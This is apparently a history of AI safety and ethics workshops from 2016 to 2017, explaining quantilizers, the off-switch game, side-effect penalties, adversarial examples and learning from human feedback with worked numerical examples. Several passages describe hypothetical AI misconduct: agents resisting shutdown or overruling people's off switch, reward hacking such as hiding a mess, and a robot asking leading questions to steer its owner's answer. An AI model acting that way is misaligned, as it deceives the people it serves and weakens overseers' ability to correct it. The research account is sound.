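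Conn is more likely to be right, because she published her account four days after the workshop and captioned a photograph of the panel with the seven names. The list in Albrecht and colleagues matches the January schedule exactly, so the magazine may have printed the planned panel. Other parts of the plan had also changed. Conn names Soares and Jacob Steinhardt among the afternoon's speakers, but not Fallenstein or Liang. Her list of panellists, who discussed research priorities, includes the president of AAAI (Dietterich) and a MIRI researcher (Soares).

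The panellists and the audience worried about designers who would use AI unethically and about hackers who would misuse a good system. One example that combined these worries was an AI system that could help voters find the candidate who best serves their needs. The concern was how anyone would know whether its makers had secretly built it to favour one candidate. Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist in the audience, asked whether an AI system should be able to feel pain. A long discussion followed about whether anyone could or should create an entity that suffers.

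### Walsh on the singularity

Walsh's own talk, "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen", caused the most argument. The singularity is a point at which machine intelligence would begin runaway growth because each generation of machines designs a better one. According to Conn, Walsh began by arguing that people know far more than their ancestors did but do not learn any faster, and that a new language is as hard to learn as it ever was. Since people have not taught themselves to learn faster, he saw no reason to expect that machines would.

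The comparison shows that gaining knowledge doesn't necessarily make someone a better learner, but it supports less than he wanted it to. People cannot redesign or copy their own brains, whereas engineers can move a program to faster hardware or replace its learning algorithm, and a sufficiently capable program might make these changes to itself.

His other argument was that even if machines do improve themselves, the improvement need not be exponential. Conn reports his alternative as intelligence that "increases by half for each generation" and so stays limited. Taken literally, that means growth of 50 per cent per generation, which is exponential and has no limit, so he presumably meant that each gain is half the size of the one before. Suppose a system starts at 100 and the first redesign adds 10, the next 5 and the next 2.5. The gains add up to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 20, so the system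 never gets past 120. If each redesign added 10 per cent instead, the system would reach about 259 after ten generations and keep growing.

More generally, if the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the previous one, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r) when r is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise. Nobody in Phoenix could have known r. Even if there is a ceiling, it may be very high. With a first gain of 10 and an r of 0.99, the system in the example would approach 1,100. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to doubt an explosion, but not to doubt that machines will surpass people. Walsh accepted this and expected superintelligent systems of some kind. He closed with his worries about weapons and jobs.

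Audience members objected during and after the talk, giving various reasons why an explosion was likely. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that Walsh was arguing that a singularity might not happen and the audience that it might, and that the two views are consistent. He added that as long as nobody is sure, it is wise to do research and plan ahead. Murray Shanahan had given Andrew Ng much the same answer in Montreal, and it has the same weakness here. Conn adds, as Victoria Krakovna had earlier, that AI carries risks even without an intelligence explosion. The shutdown problem from Austin is a good example, since it arises however slowly an agent becomes able to interfere with its programmers.

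### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a design that would make very capable agents less dangerous even if their utility function was wrong. Her paper, which MIRI had announced in November 2015, starts with an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only the winnings, the agent has no reason to avoid causing a crash. The programmers could add a penalty for crashes, but they would also have to anticipate every other kind of harm.

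Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, does not look for the best action. It needs a utility function, a fraction q, and a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action if somebody trustworthy, such as an experienced trader, were choosing. It then works in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best of them, down to the point where they make up a fraction q of the probability in γ.
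3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in γ.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the trader. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximiser that considers only actions the trader might take.

The design comes with a guarantee. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Neither the agent nor its programmers need to know c. Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes each remaining one more probable, but by a factor of 1/q at most. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and therefore

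> E[c under Q] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) = (1/q) × E[c under γ]

In words, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm to expect from the trader.

In an invented example, a trader is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 plans, which earn $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $1,000. The $1,000 plan also crashes the market and costs other people $1 million, a loss the utility function leaves out.

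| Rule | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the trader (q = 1) | $500.50 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | $950.50 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | $995.50 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Maximise profit | $1,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

The example is a worst case because the one harmful plan ranks highest, and the expected harm is exactly 1/q times the trader's. Even so, the agent with q = 0.1 gets most of the available profit with a hundredth of the maximiser's expected harm. Reducing q further adds very little profit and makes the risk ten times as high.

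The guarantee's value depends on the base distribution. The distribution has to come from a trusted person whose expected harm is so low that ten or a hundred times as much would still be tolerable. It also has to include actions that accomplish the task, because a quantilizer will never find a solution the trusted person would never have tried. The design is therefore unsuitable for problems that people cannot solve, and solving those problems is among the main reasons for wanting very capable AI.

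Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. If an agent quantilizes three decisions in a row with q = 0.1, it may carry out a harmful three-step plan up to 1,000 times as often as the trader would. The agent could keep the factor at 10 by quantilizing over whole plans instead, but it would then need a reliable model of how the trader behaves over a whole plan. Taylor's design suits limited tasks best, and her title proposes quantilizers only "for limited optimization".

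### Philosophers and lawyers in New York

IJCAI in New York, five months after Phoenix, included a workshop called "Ethics for Artificial Intelligence". Three of its four organisers came from Oxford: the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington. The fourth, Christopher Megone, worked at Leeds. Russell, Rossi, Conitzer and Bart Selman were among the ten members of the programme committee. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, states that much of the debate on the dangers of AI had taken place in "a scientific vacuum", without the experience of practising AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute funded bursaries for some people who could not otherwise have attended.

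The workshop took place on 9 July 2016 and had eleven talks, most in 40-minute slots. The talks before lunch were mainly about existing technology. Robert Wortham and his co-authors presented early results suggesting that people understand a robot better when they can see how it selects its actions. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan used automated trading as a test case for regulating autonomous agents in general. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar, argued that no moral theory can settle whether robots call for new criminal laws, and that nobody has enough data on their behaviour to price insurance for them. He recommended following a Japanese model and setting up special zones with looser rules, where legislators could find out what rules they need.

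The afternoon speakers discussed more powerful machines, and several criticised how others talked about the subject. Their summaries are in the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio blamed public fear of uncontrollable AI partly on the word "autonomy", which leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy. They also described a "sociotechnical blindness" to the people who design and deploy a system at every stage. Walsh repeated his case against the singularity. Soares then presented early ideas for using labelled examples to teach a system what to value.

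Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy observed that nearly all the literature on AI safety was about mistakes, and discussed people who would build a malevolent system on purpose. Proposals such as quantilizers and shutdown buttons do not address this case, because they all assume programmers who want to install them.

Wolfhart Totschnig objected to treating a future superintelligence as a technological problem of controlling what the machine will do, an approach he found in *Superintelligence* and other works. He argued that it rests on doubtful assumptions about intelligent agents, and that trying to control the machine might cause the catastrophe that control is supposed to prevent. He preferred to treat superintelligence as a political problem of peaceful coexistence between agents who are vulnerable to each other. But Bostrom feared a machine so much more capable than people that they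 could no longer threaten it, and such a machine would have little need to negotiate. Totschnig's proposal is more plausible for a world with many AI systems, none far ahead of the rest.

The abstracts also include a paper by Nicholaos Jones that is not in the timetable. It takes up the weak point in the Andersons' plan from Austin to train a care robot on the judgements of ethicists, namely that ethicists disagree. Jones adapted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

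> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a robot and an ethicist agree on 80 per cent of cases, and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A robot would pass if it agreed with ethicists closely enough, even though the ethicists disagree among themselves. This gives programmers a numerical target, but somebody must still decide how high the target should be and who counts as an expert.

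### The off-switch game

Walsh chaired the AAAI workshop for a third time on 4 February 2017 in San Francisco. Five of the six committee members, including Walsh, had presented work in Phoenix, and the sixth was Boddington. The programme for AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* has ten contributed talks, including "An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence" by Sander Beckers and a paper by Alexandra Coman and others on AI systems that rebel. Milind Tambe gave an invited talk on using AI for social good. There was no session for grant holders this time. The organisers had dropped "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" from their list of topics and added value alignment, which was also the subject of the closing panel with Russell, Conitzer, Matthias Scheutz and Walsh.

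Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley returned to the shutdown button problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). They pursued a remedy that Soares and colleagues had doubted in Austin, making the agent uncertain about its own objective. The programme credits the talk to three of them, but the published paper also lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, as first author.

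In the game, a robot can take an action but does not know u, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it is about to do and let them decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot believes that u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows u and, if rational, switches the robot off only when u is negative.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
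|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | no action, no gain or loss | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the person removes the bad outcome and leaves the good one. It can never be worse than the other options if the person is rational, since the average of "u or zero, whichever is larger" is at least as large as the average of u and at least as large as zero:

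> E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, and the person's decision to switch it off is evidence about those preferences. It therefore needs no separate reward for shutting down, the quantity that Soares and colleagues could not set correctly. But its incentive to keep the off switch available comes entirely from its uncertainty about u. If the robot is certain that u is +10, it expects 10 whether it acts or defers, so it no longer has that incentive.

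Real people make mistakes. Let the person make the wrong decision with probability ε, whether u is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

> 0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.4 × ε × (−10) = 6 − 10ε

If the person errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 5, still well above the 2 from acting at once. The two are equal at ε = 0.4, and acting is better if the person is less reliable than that. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, and the stakes remain plus or minus 10, deferring is worth 10(p − ε) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is therefore better when ε is less than 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The next table shows the results for a person who errs 5 per cent of the time.

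| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

A sensible designer would sometimes want the robot to ignore the switch. A driverless car, for example, should not stop on a motorway because a small child has pressed a button. But p is only the robot's belief. A robot that is right 99 times out of 100 may reasonably overrule a person who is right 95 times, but a robot with a faulty model of human wishes can be just as confident, and people most need to be able to stop that robot. Soares and colleagues had made much the same objection two years earlier. The game shows that a well-designed uncertain agent has a reason to accept correction, which Soares and colleagues had not managed to provide with any fixed pair of utility functions. However, it does not protect against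 errors in the design of the uncertainty.

### AIES, 2018 to 2020

On 20 September 2017 the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, announced a new conference in partnership with AAAI. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) took its name from the workshops in Phoenix and San Francisco. Papers were due by 31 October for a meeting in New Orleans in February 2018, alongside AAAI's own conference (ACM SIGAI, *New Conference*, 2017).

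Many of the people came from the workshops as well. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists five steering committee members: Conitzer, Rossi, Sven Koenig, Subbarao Kambhampati and Bobby Schnabel. Conitzer and Rossi had both presented grant-funded projects in Phoenix, and Koenig had co-edited the Phoenix papers. Rossi was also one of four programme chairs, with Jason Furman for jobs, Gary Marchant for law and Huw Price for philosophy. Furman had been President Obama's chief economist. Walsh, Boddington and Goldsmith reviewed papers, and Walsh later wrote the preface to the 2020 proceedings with Markham, Powles and colleagues (*Proceedings Abstract*, 2020).

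The new conference had far more money than a workshop. Its sponsors in 2018 were the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (a charity concerned with humanity's long-term survival), DeepMind's ethics unit, IBM, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. Their money went to students, invited speakers and social events, and kept the registration fee down. Sixty-five students applied for support and 20 received it. AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists ten sponsors for that year, including Google, Facebook, Amazon, the US National Science Foundation and, again, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

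The first conference sold out at over 300 registrations, according to a retrospective in ACM's newsletter, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The organisers accepted 61 of 162 submissions (38 per cent). The 2019 programme in Honolulu had 34 papers as talks and 35 as posters with a brief presentation (AIES, 2019). AIES's *Proceedings of the 2020 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2020) reports that submissions rose to 211 for the New York conference in February 2020, and that the organisers accepted 34 as talks and 37 as posters (34 per cent in all).

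Long-term safety had a visible place at the first conference, which opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The first session of papers was on value alignment, but only one of its four papers, Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", was about the control of advanced AI. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the kind of model behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve an objective that only the person knows. The other three papers were about norms, about preferences and ethical principles, and about robots that move politely among people.

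Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad presented the Moral Machine, an online game based on the trolley problem, in which three million people had made 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. They found clusters of countries with markedly different preferences, which makes it harder to say whose values a machine should share. In another invited talk, Patrick Lin argued that ordinary decisions, such as where in its lane a car should drive, pose dilemmas too, because they set one good value against another. He doubted that giving a machine good values would settle these dilemmas.

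The next table counts safety papers at the AAAI workshops and at AIES. The Phoenix count uses the eleven papers that dblp lists for the published volume, which lacks Walsh's talk and one by Joanna Bryson. The San Francisco count uses the contributed talks, and the AIES counts use the programme guides and, for 2020, AIES's *Accepted papers*. The 2018 guide has 60 titles, one fewer than the official number of acceptances. "Alignment and control" covers papers on matching a system's objectives to human values, keeping it correctable or limiting its side effects. "All safety" adds papers on accidents, misuse, races between developers and the long-term course of AI. Titles are an imperfect guide to content, and another reader might classify two or three papers differently in any year.

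| Meeting | Papers | Alignment and control | All safety | Share | Fairness, bias or discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix 2016 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| San Francisco 2017 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 30% | 0 |
| AIES 2018 | 60 | 3 | 6 | 10% | 11 |
| AIES 2019 | 69 | 2 | 3 | 4% | 18 |
| AIES 2020 | 71 | 3 | 7 | 10% | 19 |

The number of safety papers hardly changed, but their share fell because the conference attracted so much other work. Papers on fairness, absent from both workshop programmes, made up more than a quarter of the total by 2019. They dealt with systems that companies and public bodies were already using, and often with measurable harm. The best student paper of 2019, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, examined what happened after auditors publicly named commercial AI products with biased results. The organisers' 2019 call for papers, reproduced in PhilEvents' *AAAI/ACM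 Conference on AI, Ethics and Society*, put value alignment first in its list of issues. The list in their 2020 preface started with privacy and omitted value alignment, though it kept "safety and security". Anca Dragan, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, gave an invited talk in 2019 on how people and robots can specify objectives together. None of the five invited talks in 2020 had a title about advanced AI.

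Safety research continued at AIES, and at least one project ran through the whole period. In Phoenix, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had presented a poster on teaching human values to machines through stories. At AIES 2020, they and two co-authors presented models trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. The models learned to classify descriptions of situations as normative or not, depending on which boy's behaviour they resembled. According to the abstract in EasyChair (2020), the team also tested the models on two unrelated tasks with little or no further training. They proposed this as a starting point for an agent that would then learn from people's behaviour. The comic strip makes clear labels easy to obtain, but they reflect one publisher's idea of good manners, and few of the dilemmas that speakers had discussed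 since Austin offer such a clear example of good behaviour.

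## 2016 and 2017: reliability and alignment workshops at ICML and NIPS

### "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild"

The AAAI workshops kept "ethics" in their titles, but researchers who wanted to discuss safety at the machine learning conferences mostly called it reliability. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and five colleagues ran the first workshop on "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, and two more followed within fourteen months. Steinhardt, Thomas Dietterich and Jessica Taylor had all contributed to the AAAI workshop in Phoenix that February, but the organisers must have planned the ICML workshop earlier, because proposals were due the day before the Phoenix workshop.

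The table draws mainly on the organisers' calls for papers: Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016) for New York, a second *CfP* by Steinhardt (2016) for Barcelona and Weller's *CfP* (2017) for Sydney.

| Edition | Organisers | Sponsors named in the call | Main topics in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, New York, 23 June 2016 | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Percy Liang, Andrew Critch, Taylor, Adrian Weller | None | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
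| NIPS, Barcelona, 9 December 2016 | Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Weller, David Duvenaud, Liang | Open Philanthropy Project, CSER, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
| ICML, Sydney, 11 August 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Smitha Milli | None | Robustness, awareness, adaptation |

Critch and Taylor worked at MIRI, which had nobody on the later committees. The three sponsors in Barcelona were the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project and two research centres linked to Cambridge, Weller's university.

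CSER counted 29 papers at the Barcelona workshop. For Sydney, ICML (2017) listed the organisers and the room but no speakers or papers. Submissions there could be up to four pages long, and the organisers set two deadlines so that people who needed to arrange travel could get an early answer. The workshop was one of 50 that NIPS (2016) lists over two days, 28 of them on the same Friday, and one of 22 at ICML in 2017.

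A robust system keeps working when its inputs differ from what its designers expected, perhaps because somebody has deliberately altered them. In Barcelona, Yishay Mansour modelled this as a game between a predictor and an adversary who can corrupt the evidence under fixed rules. In an invented example, a spam filter based on wording sorts 95 per cent of mail correctly, but only 50 per cent once spammers change their wording. Another filter, based on the sender's record, gets 85 per cent right in either case. A program that learns only from past mail would choose the first filter, while one designed for the worst case would choose the second, which is ten percentage points less accurate when nobody attacks.

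Awareness means that a system can detect when its predictions are no longer reliable. If a driverless car trained on dry roads encounters snow, it should detect that its camera images are unlike its training data, slow down and request help. The car's confidence in its predictions may not drop, because learning systems can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs.

Adaptation is adjusting to the change as well as noticing it. Suppose a diagnostic program is wrong about 2 per cent of younger patients and 20 per cent of older ones, and that 90 per cent of its training records come from younger patients. Its average error on patients like these is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent. At a second hospital, where half the patients are older, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 per cent. A standard correction is to train the program again and give each old record x a weight:

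> w(x) = p(x at the new hospital) / p(x in the training records)

An older patient's record now counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and a younger patient's about 0.56 times, so errors on older patients have more influence on training. This method assumes that the same symptoms mean the same thing in both hospitals. It also fails if the training records contain no older patients, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. In his call for the New York workshop, Steinhardt asked specifically about cases with "zero distributional overlap".

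### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) appeared online on 21 June, two days before the New York workshop. Steinhardt was one of its six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They use an office cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (negative side effects), or hide a mess instead of removing it (reward hacking). It cannot ask about every object it finds, so it has to learn from a few answers which objects to throw away, such as sweet wrappers, and which to keep, such as mobile phones (scalable oversight). It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional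 shift).

All of these are accidents, which *Concrete Problems* defines as harmful, unintended behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another mistake in building the system. It describes public discussion as concentrated on extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents, and calls these unnecessary for a productive discussion, which they can make speculative and imprecise. Soares and colleagues had started with an agent clever enough to resist its programmers. *Concrete Problems* mentions shutdown only in a parenthesis in its section on side effects, as an interesting problem in its own right. Its authors expected their five problems to become more important as systems gained autonomy, so they disagreed with writers on superintelligence mainly about where to begin.

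Their treatment of side effects shows what they meant by a concrete problem. If a robot's only reward is for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. Penalising each kind of damage separately is no more practical here than it was for Taylor's stock-trading agent, so the designers could instead penalise change in general:

> reward = reward for the task − λ × d(present state, initial state)

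Here d measures how different two states of the room are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But this robot has an incentive to prevent all change, including changes people make. If somebody moves a chair, the robot gains by putting it back.

It is better to compare what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. That removes the incentive to interfere with other people's chairs, but "nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may cause an accident. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if they record the position of its blades, but not if they record only that it is on.

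"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing influence, so that a robot would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to use the water there. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent two options, and so only one bit of empowerment. A person who writes down everything the agent does gives the agent far more, even if the notes affect nothing. Penalizing empowerment could also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove its option of breaking the vase later.

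None of these proposals solves the problem, and the authors don't claim that they do. Unlike much of the earlier writing on the subject, though, they can be tested by a student, who can build a small simulated room and see which penalties fail. The paper cannot have prompted the first reliability workshop, whose call had been out since April. Steinhardt's part in both better explains the resemblance. The paper could have influenced the second workshop, because proposals for NIPS were due four weeks after it appeared. Two of its authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, returned to similar headings in a 2021 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Carlini, which divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", meaning the reduction of hazards in deployment.

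### Long-term safety in the calls and on the posters

All three calls used driverless cars and automated surgical assistants as examples, but the New York call also invited work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial in the long run", much the same aim as the open letter from Puerto Rico. Its questions included how an agent should act when it is uncertain about its loss function, the measure of error that a learning system tries to minimise. This was close to the remedy that Soares and colleagues had rejected in Austin. Another question was how people could intervene when something goes wrong, which is a milder form of the shutdown problem.

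The Barcelona call replaced "the long run" with a question about autonomous systems on a scale where "human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". It also added value learning, with questions about how a system should act if it is unsure of its values and whether it would reflect those of its users. The official abstract, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only four topics, and value learning is not among them. The 2017 abstract, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, was also narrower than the full call. It covers robustness, awareness and adaptation, along with the human factors that affect each, but further down the full call the organisers also invited papers on value alignment and on reward hacking, which was one of the five headings in *Concrete Problems*.

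The subjects closest to long-term safety appeared more in the detailed questions than in the summaries. The organisers may have been cautious about how colleagues would react, but the wording also made sense because they wanted people from security, causal inference and human-robot interaction to come, and most of their questions apply equally to a car and to a hypothetical superintelligence.

The Barcelona timetable lists twelve talks, grouped below by title. Doug Tygar's entry has no title, so his talk is grouped by the field he is known for, computer security.

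| Subject | Talks | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering practice | 4 | Zinkevich; Sculley (twice); Kochenderfer on avoiding aircraft collisions |
| Attacks, bugs and corrupted data | 4 | Mansour, Tygar, Goodfellow, Suciu |
| Changed conditions and causal inference | 2 | Liu, Hill |
| Predictions from self-interested experts | 1 | Schrijvers |
| Learning objectives | 1 | Dragan |

Anca Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives" is the only talk title about what a system's objectives should be. The closing session was about how hard it is to make machine learning reliable in practice. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out three papers from this workshop as relevant to long-term safety, and none of them is in the list of talks.

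Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function from people while already trying to maximize its reward. In an invented example, a household robot does not know whether its owner wants it to clean or to cook. It can earn 10 for cleaning if the owner wants cleaning, but only 4 for cooking if the owner wants cooking, because it cooks badly. A neutral question produces each answer half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A leading question makes the owner say "clean" nine times out of ten, which raises the expected reward to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The robot therefore prefers the leading question. Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to reduce this incentive. Their result supports the warning from Austin that uncertainty about values does not make an agent safe if the rule for resolving that uncertainty is unsafe.

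Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell studied the bad effects of rewarding a robot for compliance in a version of the off-switch game. The third paper, by Zachary Lipton and others, was about a more familiar failure, in which a learning agent repeats a catastrophic mistake it had learned to avoid. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, its recent experience no longer contains any, so it gradually forgets the danger. The team's remedy, "intrinsic fear", is a separate model that estimates how likely a situation is to end in catastrophe within a certain number of steps. It is useful for any system that learns by trial and error, regardless of one's views about superintelligence.

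CSER described all 29 papers as "cutting-edge papers in AI safety" and said that regular workshops embed safety in the wider field and give authors somewhere to publish. Krakovna was choosing highlights, so at least three of the papers were on long-term problems. But CSER, which had helped to pay for the event, was counting papers about reliability in a broad sense. Judging by the talks, many of their authors would have done the same work without any interest in existential risk.

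### "Aligned Artificial Intelligence"

A year later the organisers put the narrower subject, alignment, in the title. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger and Dragan held "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" at NIPS in Long Beach, California, on 9 December 2017. Their NeurIPS abstract starts with a common problem among people, that an employee or agent may have different incentives from the person they work for. The organisers expected the same problem with artificial agents and pointed out that learning systems already "hack" their reward functions. They set three challenges: learning complicated rewards that match what people prefer, engineering reliable systems (the whole subject in Barcelona), and coping with people and machines that have limited information and make mistakes.

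The programme changed accordingly. NeurIPS lists six half-hour talks, by Satinder Singh, Ian Goodfellow, Gillian Hadfield, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Leike, with titles that all concern objectives, human judgement or alignment. Singh's title included "side effects", the first problem in *Concrete Problems*. The programme also had three contributed talks, a short talk on interrupting groups of agents, a poster session and a final discussion of open problems.

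Goodfellow, a researcher at Google, was well known for his work on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a program, like the pictures Fuxin Li had described in Phoenix. In his slides, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017), he claimed that using alignment to guarantee safety probably requires solving adversarial robustness first.

His slides attribute part of the weakness to neural networks being "too linear". A simple model makes the point. Suppose a program decides whether a picture shows an aeroplane by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight wᵢ. The total score then rises by

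> ε × Σ |wᵢ|

If an image has 10,000 pixels, the weights average 0.05 in size and each pixel changes by 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. A score that starts at −2, which the usual conversion turns into a 12 per cent probability of an aeroplane, ends at +3, or 95 per cent. The program's answer is now wrong, even though nobody could see the change in any one pixel.

This matters for alignment even if there is no attacker. An agent that has learned a model of what people like, and searches for the action the model rates highest, tends to find actions the model overrates, much as the attacker found changes to the picture that fooled the program. Many proposals for safe agents, including work by Hadfield-Menell, one of the workshop's organisers, rely on the agent being uncertain in unfamiliar situations so that it will hold back. Goodfellow objected that programs are often more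 confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs they classify correctly. The agent could therefore be most confident where its model is wrong, and so fail to hold back.

He also considered an agent that picks from the kinds of things people have liked before, instead of maximising their satisfaction. This resembles Taylor's quantilizer, which needs a trustworthy distribution. Goodfellow's pictures show how hard it is to learn such a distribution from data. A program trained to produce pictures of cats had added floating symbols beside the cats, apparently because it had learned the symbols as part of the concept of a cat. A quantilizer would need a much better model of human choices than anyone had of cat pictures.

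Goodfellow made his claim conditional. He noted that people hold different values, some of them bad. He also suggested that a machine might be safe without alignment if it obeyed a simpler principle, such as keeping its impact low, and that people cooperate without sharing all their values. He argued that researchers had already worked on alignment for decades, since recognising objects means learning how people prefer to categorise pictures. This may have made the subject more welcoming to a machine learning audience, but a definition that includes nearly every image classifier is too broad to be much use in studying control.

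He reported progress with two defences. One, ensemble adversarial training, trains a network on adversarial examples made for other networks, and the top ten entries at one stage of a public competition all used some form of it. But he saw "a long road ahead" and doubted that tiny changes to images were the real problem. He thought alignment researchers should study the inputs that a reward-maximising agent would actually seek out.

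Christiano's talk was called "Learning from Human Feedback", and he had a paper on the same subject in the main conference. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chooses the better one, and the program learns a reward function that accounts for these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

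> P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, this gives about 73 per cent. If people choose the second clip more often than this predicts, the program lowers its estimate for the first. The agent then practises to earn the reward the program has learned. The team used this method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which a person can judge easily but would struggle to demonstrate or describe in code. The method gives the supervisor less work, but the agent still maximises a learned model, so Goodfellow's objection applies directly.

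Leike co-wrote the same paper, and his talk, *Learning Reward Functions* (2017), presumably covered similar material. The title of Evans's *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017) suggests a limitation of such methods. A person who compares two clips in a few seconds gives a quick reaction, and might answer differently after an hour's thought or a conversation with an expert. Considered judgements are a better target for a system meant to serve people, but they take much longer to collect.

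Gillian Hadfield compared objectives for machines to contracts between people, and asked what the economic theory of incomplete contracts could teach AI designers. Nobody can write a complete contract, because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance or define every term precisely, and each has a reason to exploit what the contract leaves out. The same gaps in an objective lead to side effects and reward hacking. One difficulty is that contracts rely partly on common sense shared by the people who sign them. A builder knows not to knock down the neighbour's fence even if the contract does not mention it, but the machines of 2017 had no comparable understanding.

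### How mainstream was it?

Krakovna wrote up the conference again in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017). She felt that near-term safety was now mainstream, while "long-term safety is slowly going mainstream". She called the alignment workshop a more long-term version of the reliability workshops, and her favourite talks there were Goodfellow's and Hadfield's. She was hardly neutral, since she was a member of the institute, had spoken at the conference on how interpretability could help long-term safety, and ended her post by advertising the institute's new grants. Her account can be partly checked against the programme.

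Her claim about near-term safety is well supported. Kate Crawford gave a keynote on neglected problems of fairness, and there were workshops on security and a symposium on interpretability. The claim uses "safety" broadly, though, since many researchers in those fields would not have used the word for their own work.

She described four conference papers on long-term safety, including Christiano's. In another, Hadfield-Menell and co-authors treated a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a complete definition of it. Suppose a robot trained where there was no lava now finds lava on its shortest route. Its reward function contains no useful information about lava, so the robot considers it equally likely that crossing is worth +5, 0 or −5. The shortcut also saves 2. On average the shortcut is worth 2, so a robot that maximizes the average would take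 it. In the worst case it is worth 2 − 5 = −3, so a cautious robot goes around. Krakovna noted that a robot this cautious may avoid anything new, even something valuable such as gold.

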